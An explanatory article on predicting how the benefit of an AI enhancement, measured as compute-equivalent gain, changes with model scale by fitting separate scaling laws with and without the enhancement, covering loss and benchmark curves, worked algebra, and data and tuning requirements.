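# Predicting how the benefit of an AI enhancement changes with model scale by fitting scaling laws

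## What is the idea, and why is a test at one model size not enough?

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions or write code. Developers have two broad ways to improve them: making the next model bigger and training it on more text, or finding a better way to build, train or use a model of a given size. An enhancement is any technique added to a model or its training that improves performance. Examples include prompting the model to write out its reasoning, giving it a calculator, filtering out bad training text, and using a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training). The baseline is the same model or training recipe without the enhancement.

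Researchers usually compare models with and without an enhancement at only one or a few sizes, because large models cost so much to train. But the models that people will want to enhance a few years later are much larger, and the comparison alone doesn't show how much the technique would help a model trained with 100 times the compute. One proposal is to measure models of several sizes and fit two scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to scale. One is fitted to the results with the enhancement and the other to the results without it. The gap between the two curves at a larger size is the predicted benefit for a model that nobody has trained yet.

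"Compute" here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. The growth comes in jumps, though. Each GPT release used to be roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, until GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the main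 phase of learning from text.

Developers want to forecast how much a change will help a very large model before they commit to the training run, which they can typically afford only once. A change that helps a small model may give no benefit in a large one, or a much greater benefit. Evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, want the forecast because other people will go on adding prompts, tools and further training to the released model. The abilities that evaluators measure are therefore only a lower bound on what it may later do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made that point in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, where they recommended a safety margin and also proposed this kind of forecast.

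### Loss and the power law

The best-studied scaling laws concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's newest models when predicting OpenAI's own code. Losses on other text are not comparable, because some text is easier to predict.

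The usual formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is not perfectly predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

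Hoffmann and colleagues got some of the constants wrong because their fitting program stopped too early and they rounded the results in print. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the law, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes 100 times the compute, the loss falls to about 1.89. Most of the remaining loss is E, which scaling cannot reduce. The constants are also imprecise, even though the fit used 240 models. The standard error on B is 1293, more than half its value.

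Developers can use the same law to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The best division, called compute-optimal, is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this ratio still holds under three different interpretations of the original models' parameter counts. If the baseline's compute is divided badly, an enhancement can look better than it is.

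### Benchmark scores and their S-shaped curve

Many enhancements have benefits that loss does not measure. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning steps before it answers, greatly raises what the model can do without lowering its loss. Access to a calculator also doesn't help a model predict ordinary text. Measuring the benefit of a prompt or a tool therefore requires benchmark scores, usually the percentage of correct answers on a fixed set of questions.

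Scores follow a different curve from loss. A weak model guesses, so at first more compute barely raises its score. The score then climbs, and flattens again when few wrong answers remain. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, it forms a stretched S. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found this shape in 130 training runs at Apple and described it with a short formula, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that pure guessing counted as zero. Curves fitted to their smaller runs predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger to within about two percentage points on average. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such predictions would hold for runs 100 times larger.

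*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across about 7,000 public models. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and an S-curve fitted these scores well. On four of six benchmarks, the curve fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept beating the curve fitted to older ones at the same compute, which shows that a baseline curve can go out of date.

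### Two ways to measure a benefit

The simplest measure of an enhancement is the gain in points, which is the benchmark score with the enhancement minus the score without it. This gain is easy to obtain but hard to compare across benchmarks, because ten points on a competition mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress.

Davidson and colleagues therefore translated gains into a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the factor by which the baseline's training compute would have to grow to match the enhanced model. They set out four steps for computing it:

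1. Train a baseline model with compute C, divided optimally, and measure its score p.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the baseline would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the CEG.

A CEG of 5 means that the technique improves the score on this benchmark as much as five times the training compute would. The technique may still be less useful overall, because extra training tends to help with everything, while a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic.

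The two measures can behave quite differently as models grow. Take an invented benchmark whose baseline scores follow an S-curve from 0 to 100, and an enhancement that is worth exactly five times the compute at every scale:

| Training compute | Baseline score | Enhanced score | Gain in points | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10.0 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 100× | 45.1 | 62.3 | 17.2 | 5 |
| 10,000× | 85.8 | 92.4 | 6.6 | 5 |

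Someone who tested only the smallest model and expected another 8 points at 100 times the compute would be wrong by half. Testing the two smaller models would suggest that the technique gets better with scale, but the gain shrinks at the third. The technique is the same in every row. The gain changes because the baseline moves along its curve, from the slow start through the steep middle to the flat top.

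Switching to the CEG removes this problem but introduces another. We can measure p and p* at a single model size, but to estimate C′ we need to know how the baseline improves with compute, which we can't learn from one size.

### The survey of 2023

Davidson and colleagues calculated CEGs for post-training enhancements, their term for techniques applied after the main training run, using other researchers' published results rather than experiments of their own. The papers seldom contained enough data for an exact figure, so they mostly estimated lower bounds. If a small enhanced model beats a large plain one, the CEG must be at least the ratio of their training compute. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was further trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, and training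 GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the CEG on those benchmarks is above 20. The CEG was above 7 on question answering, but Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it could use a translation tool.

Most of the enhancements in the survey came out above 5, and some above 20, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A selection:

| Enhancement | CEG | Extra cost |
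|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: training in the use of tools | above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% of training compute |
| Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times the compute per answer |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 solutions | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 200 times the compute per answer |
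| LATS, an agent that plans, tests and retries | above 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times the compute per answer |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% of training compute |
| InstructGPT: training on human instructions and preferences | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% of training compute |

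Davidson and colleagues themselves gave most of the reasons to doubt these figures. For each benchmark, they normally kept the highest CEG from any pair of models. The original researchers had probably picked benchmarks on which their techniques did well. The figure for InstructGPT is based on human ratings, which its training had optimized. A high CEG can also reflect a baseline that hardly improves with compute on that benchmark, rather than a strong enhancement, because even a small gain then equals a large increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual numbers but more in the overall finding that cheap techniques can improve performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute.

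Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the survey's method again in August 2025. It fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On GPQA diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed roughly 9 times as much. Across benchmarks and model pairs, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, but each one, like the survey's, describes a model of one size.

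### Chain of thought, estimated twice

Chain-of-thought prompting is the survey's clearest example of why one figure is not enough. Davidson and colleagues first used results from Wei and colleagues, who introduced the technique in 2022 and tested it on PaLM, a family of Google models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematical word problems, writing out its reasoning improved PaLM-62B more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters did, which puts the CEG at about 9. On a task of stringing letters together, chain of thought improved the 8-billion-parameter model more than scaling it to 540 billion did, which puts the CEG above 67. The gain was smaller on many other benchmarks. The survey's summary table lists the result as "> 9 on many benchmarks".

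The figure of 9 depends a good deal on which model sizes Google built. The three PaLM models increase in size by a factor of about eight or nine at each step, so the lower bounds could only fall near those values or at 67. Google also trained all three on 780 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than 1.5 for the largest. The optimum is about 20. PaLM-540B therefore had far too little training data for its size and scored lower than it should have, which made it easier to beat. Davidson and colleagues accepted that this inflated their estimate.

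So they tried again in an appendix, with models from the AI company Anthropic that Lanham and colleagues had tested in 2023 and that were probably better trained for their size. They plotted the baseline scores of the models with 52 and 175 billion parameters against the logarithm of model size, drew a straight line through them, and found the point on that line that matched the 52-billion model's score with chain of thought. The CEG was 1.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, 1.3 on a test of logic, between 1.4 and 1.7 on four other tests, and 2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

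Chain of thought was most useful on the eighth dataset, the algebra problems of Aqua, where Davidson and colleagues report that it raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points. Yet the estimated CEG was 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought made the model equivalent to one a twentieth of its size. The estimate was this low because, without chain of thought, the 175-billion model had scored worse than the 52-billion one. The line relating score to model size therefore sloped downward, and a higher score on a downward line corresponds to a smaller model. The CEG could not express the large benefit at the larger size, and Davidson and colleagues called the estimate meaningless.

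The CEG estimates of 9 and 1.2 do not contradict each other, since they use different benchmarks and most of the second set involve less mathematics. But the main figures in both estimates come from models of nearly the same size, 62 and 52 billion parameters. Much of the gap probably reflects how steeply the baseline improved with scale in each model family, which a test at a single size cannot measure. Even the second estimate relied on a line through two points, and because such a line always fits perfectly, the fit could not show whether a line was the right shape.

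### Benefits that change with scale

Besides being hard to measure, the benefit may change as models grow, and some of the evidence in the survey suggests that it does. Solved examples in the prompt helped small versions of GPT-3 only a little but large ones a lot, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. A researcher who had tried either idea only on a small model might have dropped it. The evidence for chain of thought was mixed. Its benefit usually grew with size in PaLM, but it did not grow noticeably between 52 and 175 billion parameters in the Anthropic models, except on Aqua.

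Davidson and colleagues warned accordingly that "the CEG of an enhancement might not be the same at all scales". They calculated each one at the scale of the original experiment and declined to extend it to larger models. (If the CEG does vary, it also matters whether one counts the compute that the baseline would need to add or the compute that the enhanced model could save.)

Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots performance against the logarithm of training compute. An enhancement may shift the whole curve to the left, so that every level of performance takes, for example, a fifth of the compute it used to, and the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5 at every scale. It may also change the curve's slope. If the curve becomes steeper, the CEG grows with compute. If it becomes flatter, the CEG shrinks, and the enhancement may eventually do harm. A test at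 one model size gives only one point on each curve, which is not enough to tell whether the slope has changed.

Davidson and colleagues described a remedy in a methods appendix to their 2023 paper. Where a baseline had scores at three or more scales, they were willing to fit a curve to them and use it to convert an enhanced model's score into a CEG. They wrote that fitted scaling laws could do more than this, "since we could predict how larger models would benefit from an enhancement", but added, "We have not done this analysis." It would need results over a wider range of model sizes and scaling laws fitted both with and without the enhancement, and they suggested both for future work.

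Others have since built the dependence on scale into the definitions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, from 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025)

[Correction: the last paragraph above broke off with a repeated title. It should read as follows.]

Later papers build the dependence on scale into their definitions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances whose main benefit appears only at high compute from those that already help at low compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single CEG with a function of compute, f(C), so any one measurement gives only one value of the function. Estimating the whole function is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that better algorithms are worth the same factor at every scale. It leaves testing this assumption to future work because the test would require frontier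 models trained with substantially different amounts of compute.

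## How do two fitted curves give a forecast of the benefit?

Two fitted curves are enough to work out the CEG at any scale, with a few lines of algebra. Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes with and without an enhancement, each time dividing the compute well between parameters and text. The two-term law of Hoffmann and colleagues then reduces to a single power law in training compute C. The baseline has the loss

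E + a·C^(−α)

and the enhanced models have the loss

E + b·C^(−β)

E is the irreducible loss, which we assume for now is the same on both curves, and α and β are the exponents. Counting C in multiples of a reference run, as Chen, Vegesna and colleagues do in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), makes a and b easy to interpret. Then a is the baseline's loss at the reference run minus E, and b is the same difference for the enhanced model.

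Take an enhanced model trained with compute C, and call C′ the compute that the baseline would need to reach the same loss. E cancels from both sides, which leaves

a·C′^(−α) = b·C^(−β)

C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α)

Dividing by C gives the forecast:

CEG = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

The first factor is the CEG at the reference run, where C is 1. The second factor is the change with scale, and it depends only on the ratio of the two exponents.

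If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the CEG is the same at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) makes this assumption in its model of AI progress. It multiplies a model's parameters and training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, to give "effective" parameters and data. Doubling the effective parameters turns the term A/N^a into A/(2N)^a, which lowers the coefficient and leaves the exponent unchanged. If all enhancements worked like this, a good baseline curve and a test at one size would be enough to predict the benefit at other sizes.

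If the enhanced curve is steeper (β larger than α), the CEG grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, contrasts a technique with a CEG of 2 at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP with one whose CEG rises from 2 to 1,000 over the same range. By the formula above, that rise requires β to be only 27% larger than α.

If the enhanced curve is shallower, the CEG falls by the same percentage with each tenfold rise in compute. It reaches 1 where the curves cross, at C = (a/b)^(1/(α−β)), and beyond that point the enhancement hurts performance. Filtering the training text may be an example, since Forethought cites a paper that found it helpful at low compute and harmful at high compute.

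### Compute added and compute saved

The CEG as Davidson and colleagues define it starts from an enhanced model and counts the compute one would have to add to the baseline. One can equally start from a baseline model trained with C and count the compute that the enhancement would save. Call C″ the compute that the enhanced recipe needs to match the baseline:

b·C″^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Compute saved = C/C″ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

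*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines its function f(C) this way. Chen and colleagues do the same when they plot their "compute multiplier" against the compute of a standard model.

At the same C, the compute-added figure equals the compute-saved figure raised to the power β/α. The two therefore agree when the exponents are equal, and otherwise only at the crossing point, where both are 1. The difference hardly matters when the exponents are nearly equal, but it is large for the exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted to an older type of network and to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With those exponents, a compute-saved figure of 10 corresponds to a compute-added figure of about 24.

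Both figures are correct, but they compare different pairs of models. An evaluator who wants to know how much stronger a given model could become needs the compute added, while a developer who wants to reach a given performance with less compute needs the compute saved. There is only one ratio at a fixed loss, so stating the loss removes the ambiguity.

Chen and colleagues provide a recent example of the whole procedure. Their most effective change adds layers to the model partway through training. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25. The factor grows by about 12% for each tenfold rise in compute, which requires an exponent only about 5% larger than the baseline's if both curves have the same E. They tested the fitted curve by training a model with eight times the compute of the largest run in the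 fit, and its loss matched the curve's prediction. The projection to 10^25 FLOP is for more than 8,000 times the compute used in that test.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

Published comparisons often give a difference in loss, which looks tiny until it is converted into compute. For example, if E is zero and α is 0.05, an enhancement that lowers the loss by 2% at the reference run has a/b = 1/0.98, so the CEG is (1/0.98)^(1/α) = (1/0.98)^20, or about 1.5. The baseline would need about 50% more compute to match that 2% reduction, because its loss falls slowly with compute when the exponent is so small.

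A small change in β then decides what happens at larger scales:

| Enhanced exponent β | CEG at the reference run | CEG at 100× compute | CEG at 10,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 0.050 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.052 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.17 |

The CEG grows by about 10% for each tenfold rise in compute if β is 0.052, but shrinks by about 9% if β is 0.048, reaching 1 at roughly 25,000 times the reference compute. At 100 times the reference compute, the enhanced model's loss is only 1.1% below the baseline's in the first row, 2.0% in the second and 2.9% in the third, so telling the three cases apart requires measuring losses to within a fraction of a percent.

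An exponent of 0.05 is realistic when E is set to zero. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three new ways of passing information between a model's layers with the standard way. In models with 18 billion parameters, the new designs lowered the training loss by 1.3%, 1.7% and 2.7%. In separate scaling-law experiments, they reached the baseline's loss with 1.30, 1.35 and 1.58 times less compute. Each design's two results together imply an exponent between 0.05 and 0.06. A single factor like 1.58 applies at every scale only if the two curves have equal exponents. Otherwise, it is an average over the sizes tested.

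Setting E to zero simplifies the arithmetic but hides something important. More compute can reduce only the part of the loss above E, so the same improvement is worth more when little of that part remains. For a small improvement ΔL at loss L, the CEG is approximately

exp( ΔL / (α·(L − E)) )

Suppose the exponent is 0.15 and an enhancement lowers the loss by 0.02. The exact formula gives a CEG of 2.0 if the baseline loss is 0.2 above E, and 4.4 if it is 0.1 above E. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own losses. It says that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on its text, and that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability.

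The uncertainty about E is large compared with these distances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists fitted values from 1.68 to 2.01, which differ partly because the fits use different text. A wrong E causes little error within the measured range, because the fitted exponent shifts to compensate and keeps the slope there about right, but it causes larger errors when one extends the curves beyond that range.

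### Curves that level off at different values

So far both curves have had the same E. This is reasonable for a new optimizer or architecture tested on the same text, since E is supposed to measure how unpredictable the text is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses E = 1.9 for all its models. But a model that can look up documents has information that its baseline lacks, so its loss might level off lower. If a model is trained on a narrow selection of text, its loss on other text might level off higher.

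Write E₀ for the baseline's irreducible loss and E₁ for the enhanced one. The two no longer cancel, and the baseline needs

C′ = [ a / (E₁ − E₀ + b·C^(−β)) ]^(1/α)

If E₁ is lower than E₀, the enhanced model eventually reaches a loss that the baseline can't match with any amount of compute. The CEG rises faster and faster as compute approaches that point. If E₁ is higher than E₀, C′ approaches a fixed limit as C grows. The CEG then eventually falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in compute, and the enhanced model ends up performing worse than the baseline at the same compute.

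For example, let both exponents be 0.15, let a and b both be 0.2, and let E₁ be 0.02 lower than E₀. The enhanced loss is then 0.02 lower at every scale. The CEG is 2 at the reference run, 4.4 at 100 times the compute and about 30 at 10,000 times, and it becomes infinite at about 4.6 million times. A different enhancement with the same E as the baseline and a constant CEG of 2 would have the same loss at the reference run. At 100 times the compute, its advantage in loss would be 0.01 instead of 0.02, so a difference of only 0.01 in loss would separate a CEG that stays at 2 from one that becomes infinite.

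The CEG can also fall and then rise. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found two years later that both should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes the later law as true and derives a closed formula for the compute saved by switching to it:

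M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

With C in FLOP, the formula gives a saving of about 2.6 times at 10^16 FLOP, almost none at 10^19, 3.4 times at 10^22 and 7 times at 10^23. Under the old advice, the loss has two separate power-law terms, one from model size and one from the amount of text, so a single exponent can't describe it. Someone who fitted two simple power laws to runs between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP would have predicted that the benefit was about to disappear.

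### From compute to benchmark scores

For prompts and tools, the curves have to describe scores rather than loss. A common S-shaped curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·log₁₀(C/C₅₀)))

where C₅₀ is the compute at which the model gets half the questions right and s is the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same curve with a measure of general ability in place of compute. The slope reflects how widely the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and the same CEG brings more points. The formula also needs adjusting for tests on which a guessing model gets 25%, or on which errors in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%.

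On this curve a constant CEG multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by a constant. With a slope of 2, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and five times the compute multiplies them by about 4. The invented benchmark in the first section had a slope of 1. At a slope of 2, the same constant CEG of 5 makes the gain in points swing more widely:

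| Baseline score | Enhanced score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.6% | 5.6 |
| 33% | 66.6% | 33.6 |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 |

The baseline needs about 39 times the compute to go from 2% to 33%, and about 2,600 times to go from 2% to 95%.

If the enhancement also changes the slope, from s₀ to s₁, the CEG is a constant times C^(s₁/s₀ − 1), which is the same form as for loss but with slopes in place of exponents. If the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute, as in the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, the result is exactly the one for loss with E = 0. The forecast gain in points is the difference between the two curves at the target compute.

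Converting scores back into compute works well only in the middle of the curve. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 66.6% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. An error of that size in the second row's enhanced score would change the CEG from 5 to 4.5 or 5.6. In the third row, the standard error is only half a point, but an error of that size would change the CEG from 5 to 3.4 or 8.9, because the curve is nearly flat close to its top.

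### A baseline that is flat or has the wrong shape

Researchers with only a few scores often fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute. If the baseline gains m points for each tenfold rise in compute, then

CEG = 10^(gain/m)

With this formula, a gain of 10 points gives a CEG of 10 if m is 10, 100 if m is 5, and 100,000 if m is 2. If m is negative, a helpful technique gets a CEG below 1, as chain of thought did on Aqua.

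Davidson and colleagues used this method in several places. In one case, a model with about 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher on mathematics problems. Training the solution-checking program on every step of a solution, rather than on the final answer, added 8 points. The CEG was therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8. The 8-point gain is well below the 20-point gain from extra compute, so the line only has to be roughly right between two known scores.

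In another case, GPT-4 used an estimated 10 times the compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 15 points higher at answering questions that combine facts from several documents. LATS, the agent that plans, tests and retries, scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent. At 10 times the compute per 15 points, that gain is equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain, and it extends the line far beyond the two scores that define it.

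Their figures for Minerva show how far the method can go wrong. Google made Minerva in 2022 by training its PaLM models further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, processed so that the formulas stayed intact. Majority voting improved the scores again: the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of plain PaLM and obtained these CEGs:

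| Enhancement | MATH (competition problems) | OCWCourses (university science) | GSM8k (school word problems) | MMLU-STEM (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| Further training and majority voting | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |

On the two easier tests, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored close to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, whose training took 9 times as much compute. CEG values of 5 or 6 are thus within the range that PaLM's own scores cover. On MATH, even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, beat the largest PaLM. That comparison supports only the claim that the CEG is above 67. The much higher estimate of 1,200,000 comes from extending the line to scores that plain PaLM never reached. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high and concluded that the straight line was probably the wrong model.

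An S-curve can produce such a number. Suppose the baseline scores 2% at the reference run and 13% at ten times the compute, as on the curve above, and an enhancement truly worth 100 times the compute raises the smaller model's score to 53%. A line through the two baseline scores rises 11 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the 51-point gain converts to a CEG of about 37,000. This estimate is too high because the line misses the steep part of the curve, where the same gain takes much less compute. Near the top of the curve, the estimate is too low because a line fitted to the steep part keeps rising after the real scores have flattened.

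Requiring three or more baseline scores, as Davidson and colleagues set out to do, doesn't prevent this error, because three scores near the bottom of an S-curve can lie close to a straight line.

### Tasks that the baseline cannot do

Some enhancements have no baseline curve to convert with. An agent program can let a model run code, browse the web and keep notes between steps. Without the program, the same model can only produce text, so it scores zero on tasks such as playing Minecraft or carrying out a chemistry experiment. No amount of training compute would raise that score, so the CEG can't be calculated. Davidson and colleagues left many agent programs out of their estimates for this reason.

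A baseline that scores zero may only be at the low end of its curve, so the score doesn't prove that it will always fail. If a model fails all of 100 questions, its true success rate could be as high as about 3%. If the enhanced model gets 30% and the slope is 2, the CEG is then at least about 20, with no upper limit that can be set from the data. Testing larger baseline models would show whether the curve ever rises, but such models may not exist yet.

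Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent programs instead, with the simpler one as the baseline. The simpler program's score can improve with the size of the model inside it, so the CEG is meaningful again. However, it now measures the benefit of the better program over the simpler one, not the benefit of having an agent program at all.

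## What data and fitting methods does such a forecast need?

The algebra takes both curves as given, but a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of noisy training runs. The gap between the curves is usually much smaller than the losses themselves, so errors that hardly matter for predicting one model can swamp the predicted benefit. Recent work on fitting supports a procedure with six steps:

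1. Train models in pairs, one with the enhancement and one without, at five or more sizes. Give both members of a pair the same text and the same compute, counting any compute that the enhancement itself uses.
2. Tune the settings of both members at every size, with equal effort.
3. Repeat some runs with new random starting values to measure the noise.
4. Fit the two curves to the smaller sizes only.
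5. Predict the results for the largest pair and compare them with the measured ones. This is the hold-out test, and the gap between the curves has to pass it, not just each curve.
6. If the prediction holds, refit the curves to all the sizes and extrapolate, giving a range rather than a single number.

When the enhancement is a prompt or a tool, both members of a pair use the same trained model, so the first three steps take far less compute. Testing an optimizer, an architecture or a data filter requires a separate training run for every point on both curves.

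### How much noise is too much?

Two training runs of the same recipe end with different losses, partly because each model starts from random parameter values. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results for 485 models and used them to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws. They estimate that loss varies by up to 4% between initializations. Most published comparisons of training choices reported changes of 4% to 50%, and Choshen and colleagues found no change that was widely adopted on the basis of a smaller difference. They therefore regard a prediction error of about 4% as the best to expect from a fitted law, and as good enough for many decisions.

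An error of 4% is too large for many current enhancements. The three layer designs that Qin and colleagues tested lowered the loss by only 1.3% to 2.7%. But 4% is an upper figure, and careful experiments can have much less noise. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that predicted the losses of 112 expensive held-out runs with an average error of 0.6%, which would be impossible if those losses varied randomly by several percent.

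Detecting a change in the benefit with scale takes even more precision. In the earlier example with E set to zero, a difference of only 0.002 between the exponents determined whether the CEG grew or stayed constant. Suppose a developer trains one pair at each of two scales, 100-fold apart in compute, and the random error in each run's loss has a standard deviation of 0.23%. The estimated difference between the exponents then has a standard error of 0.001, so a true difference of 0.002 is barely detectable. If the noise were 1% per run, the developer would need to do each of the four runs about 19 times to reach the same precision.

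Some errors cancel in a comparison. Choshen and colleagues point out that if the fitted laws for two candidates are biased in the same direction, the risk of choosing the wrong one is lower than their individual errors suggest. This is a good reason to keep everything except the enhancement the same within a pair.

### Tuning both sides

Poor training settings, such as a badly chosen learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the parameters), can damage a forecast more than random noise does, especially in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. They tried random combinations of settings at each size and kept the best. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law appeared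 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

Larger models are less sensitive to tuning. The share of random combinations of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If an enhancement's inventors tune it carefully but neglect the baseline, the baseline's loss therefore rises most at the smallest sizes. The benefit then looks large in small models and seems to shrink as they grow, even if the true CEG is constant. Optimizer studies disagree partly over this kind of tuning.

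A thorough hyperparameter search is practical if most of it is done on small models. When the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. By their rule, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of combinations tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters that matter. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many runs if γ is 2 and four times as many if γ is 4. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

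Long extrapolations were unreliable even with excellent tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalize (rescale) the numbers inside them before each processing step with ones that do so afterwards. They fitted curves to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Normalizing before the step gave lower loss over the whole range. When they extended the curves, the fits predicted that normalizing afterwards would eventually give lower loss if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that normalizing before would stay ahead if both designs shared one.

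At large enough scales, comparing two curves amounts to comparing their irreducible losses, E, so the verdict there came from an assumption about E. Estimates of E from several independent samples of 128 runs each varied widely. The researchers chose the first design because it performed better where they had data and was easier to tune. The field had also settled on that design after years of work with larger models.

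### How many models, and of what sizes?

Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe minimum for a fit. Models closer in size to the target usually give better predictions, but not consistently, because a single odd run can spoil a fit to only a few models. Several small models may therefore be more useful than one large one. For the Pythia family of open models, predictions could still be reliable for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit. Choshen and colleagues also prefer training models of additional sizes, each with its own random start, to repeating the same size. If the fitted curve has the right shape, the scatter around it then shows how large the noise is.

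Their other main recommendation is to use checkpoints, the snapshots developers save during a training run, as data points. Fits that used only the end of each run did significantly worse. Checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens are best left out, because dropping them cut the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10% for Pythia and another model family, OPT.

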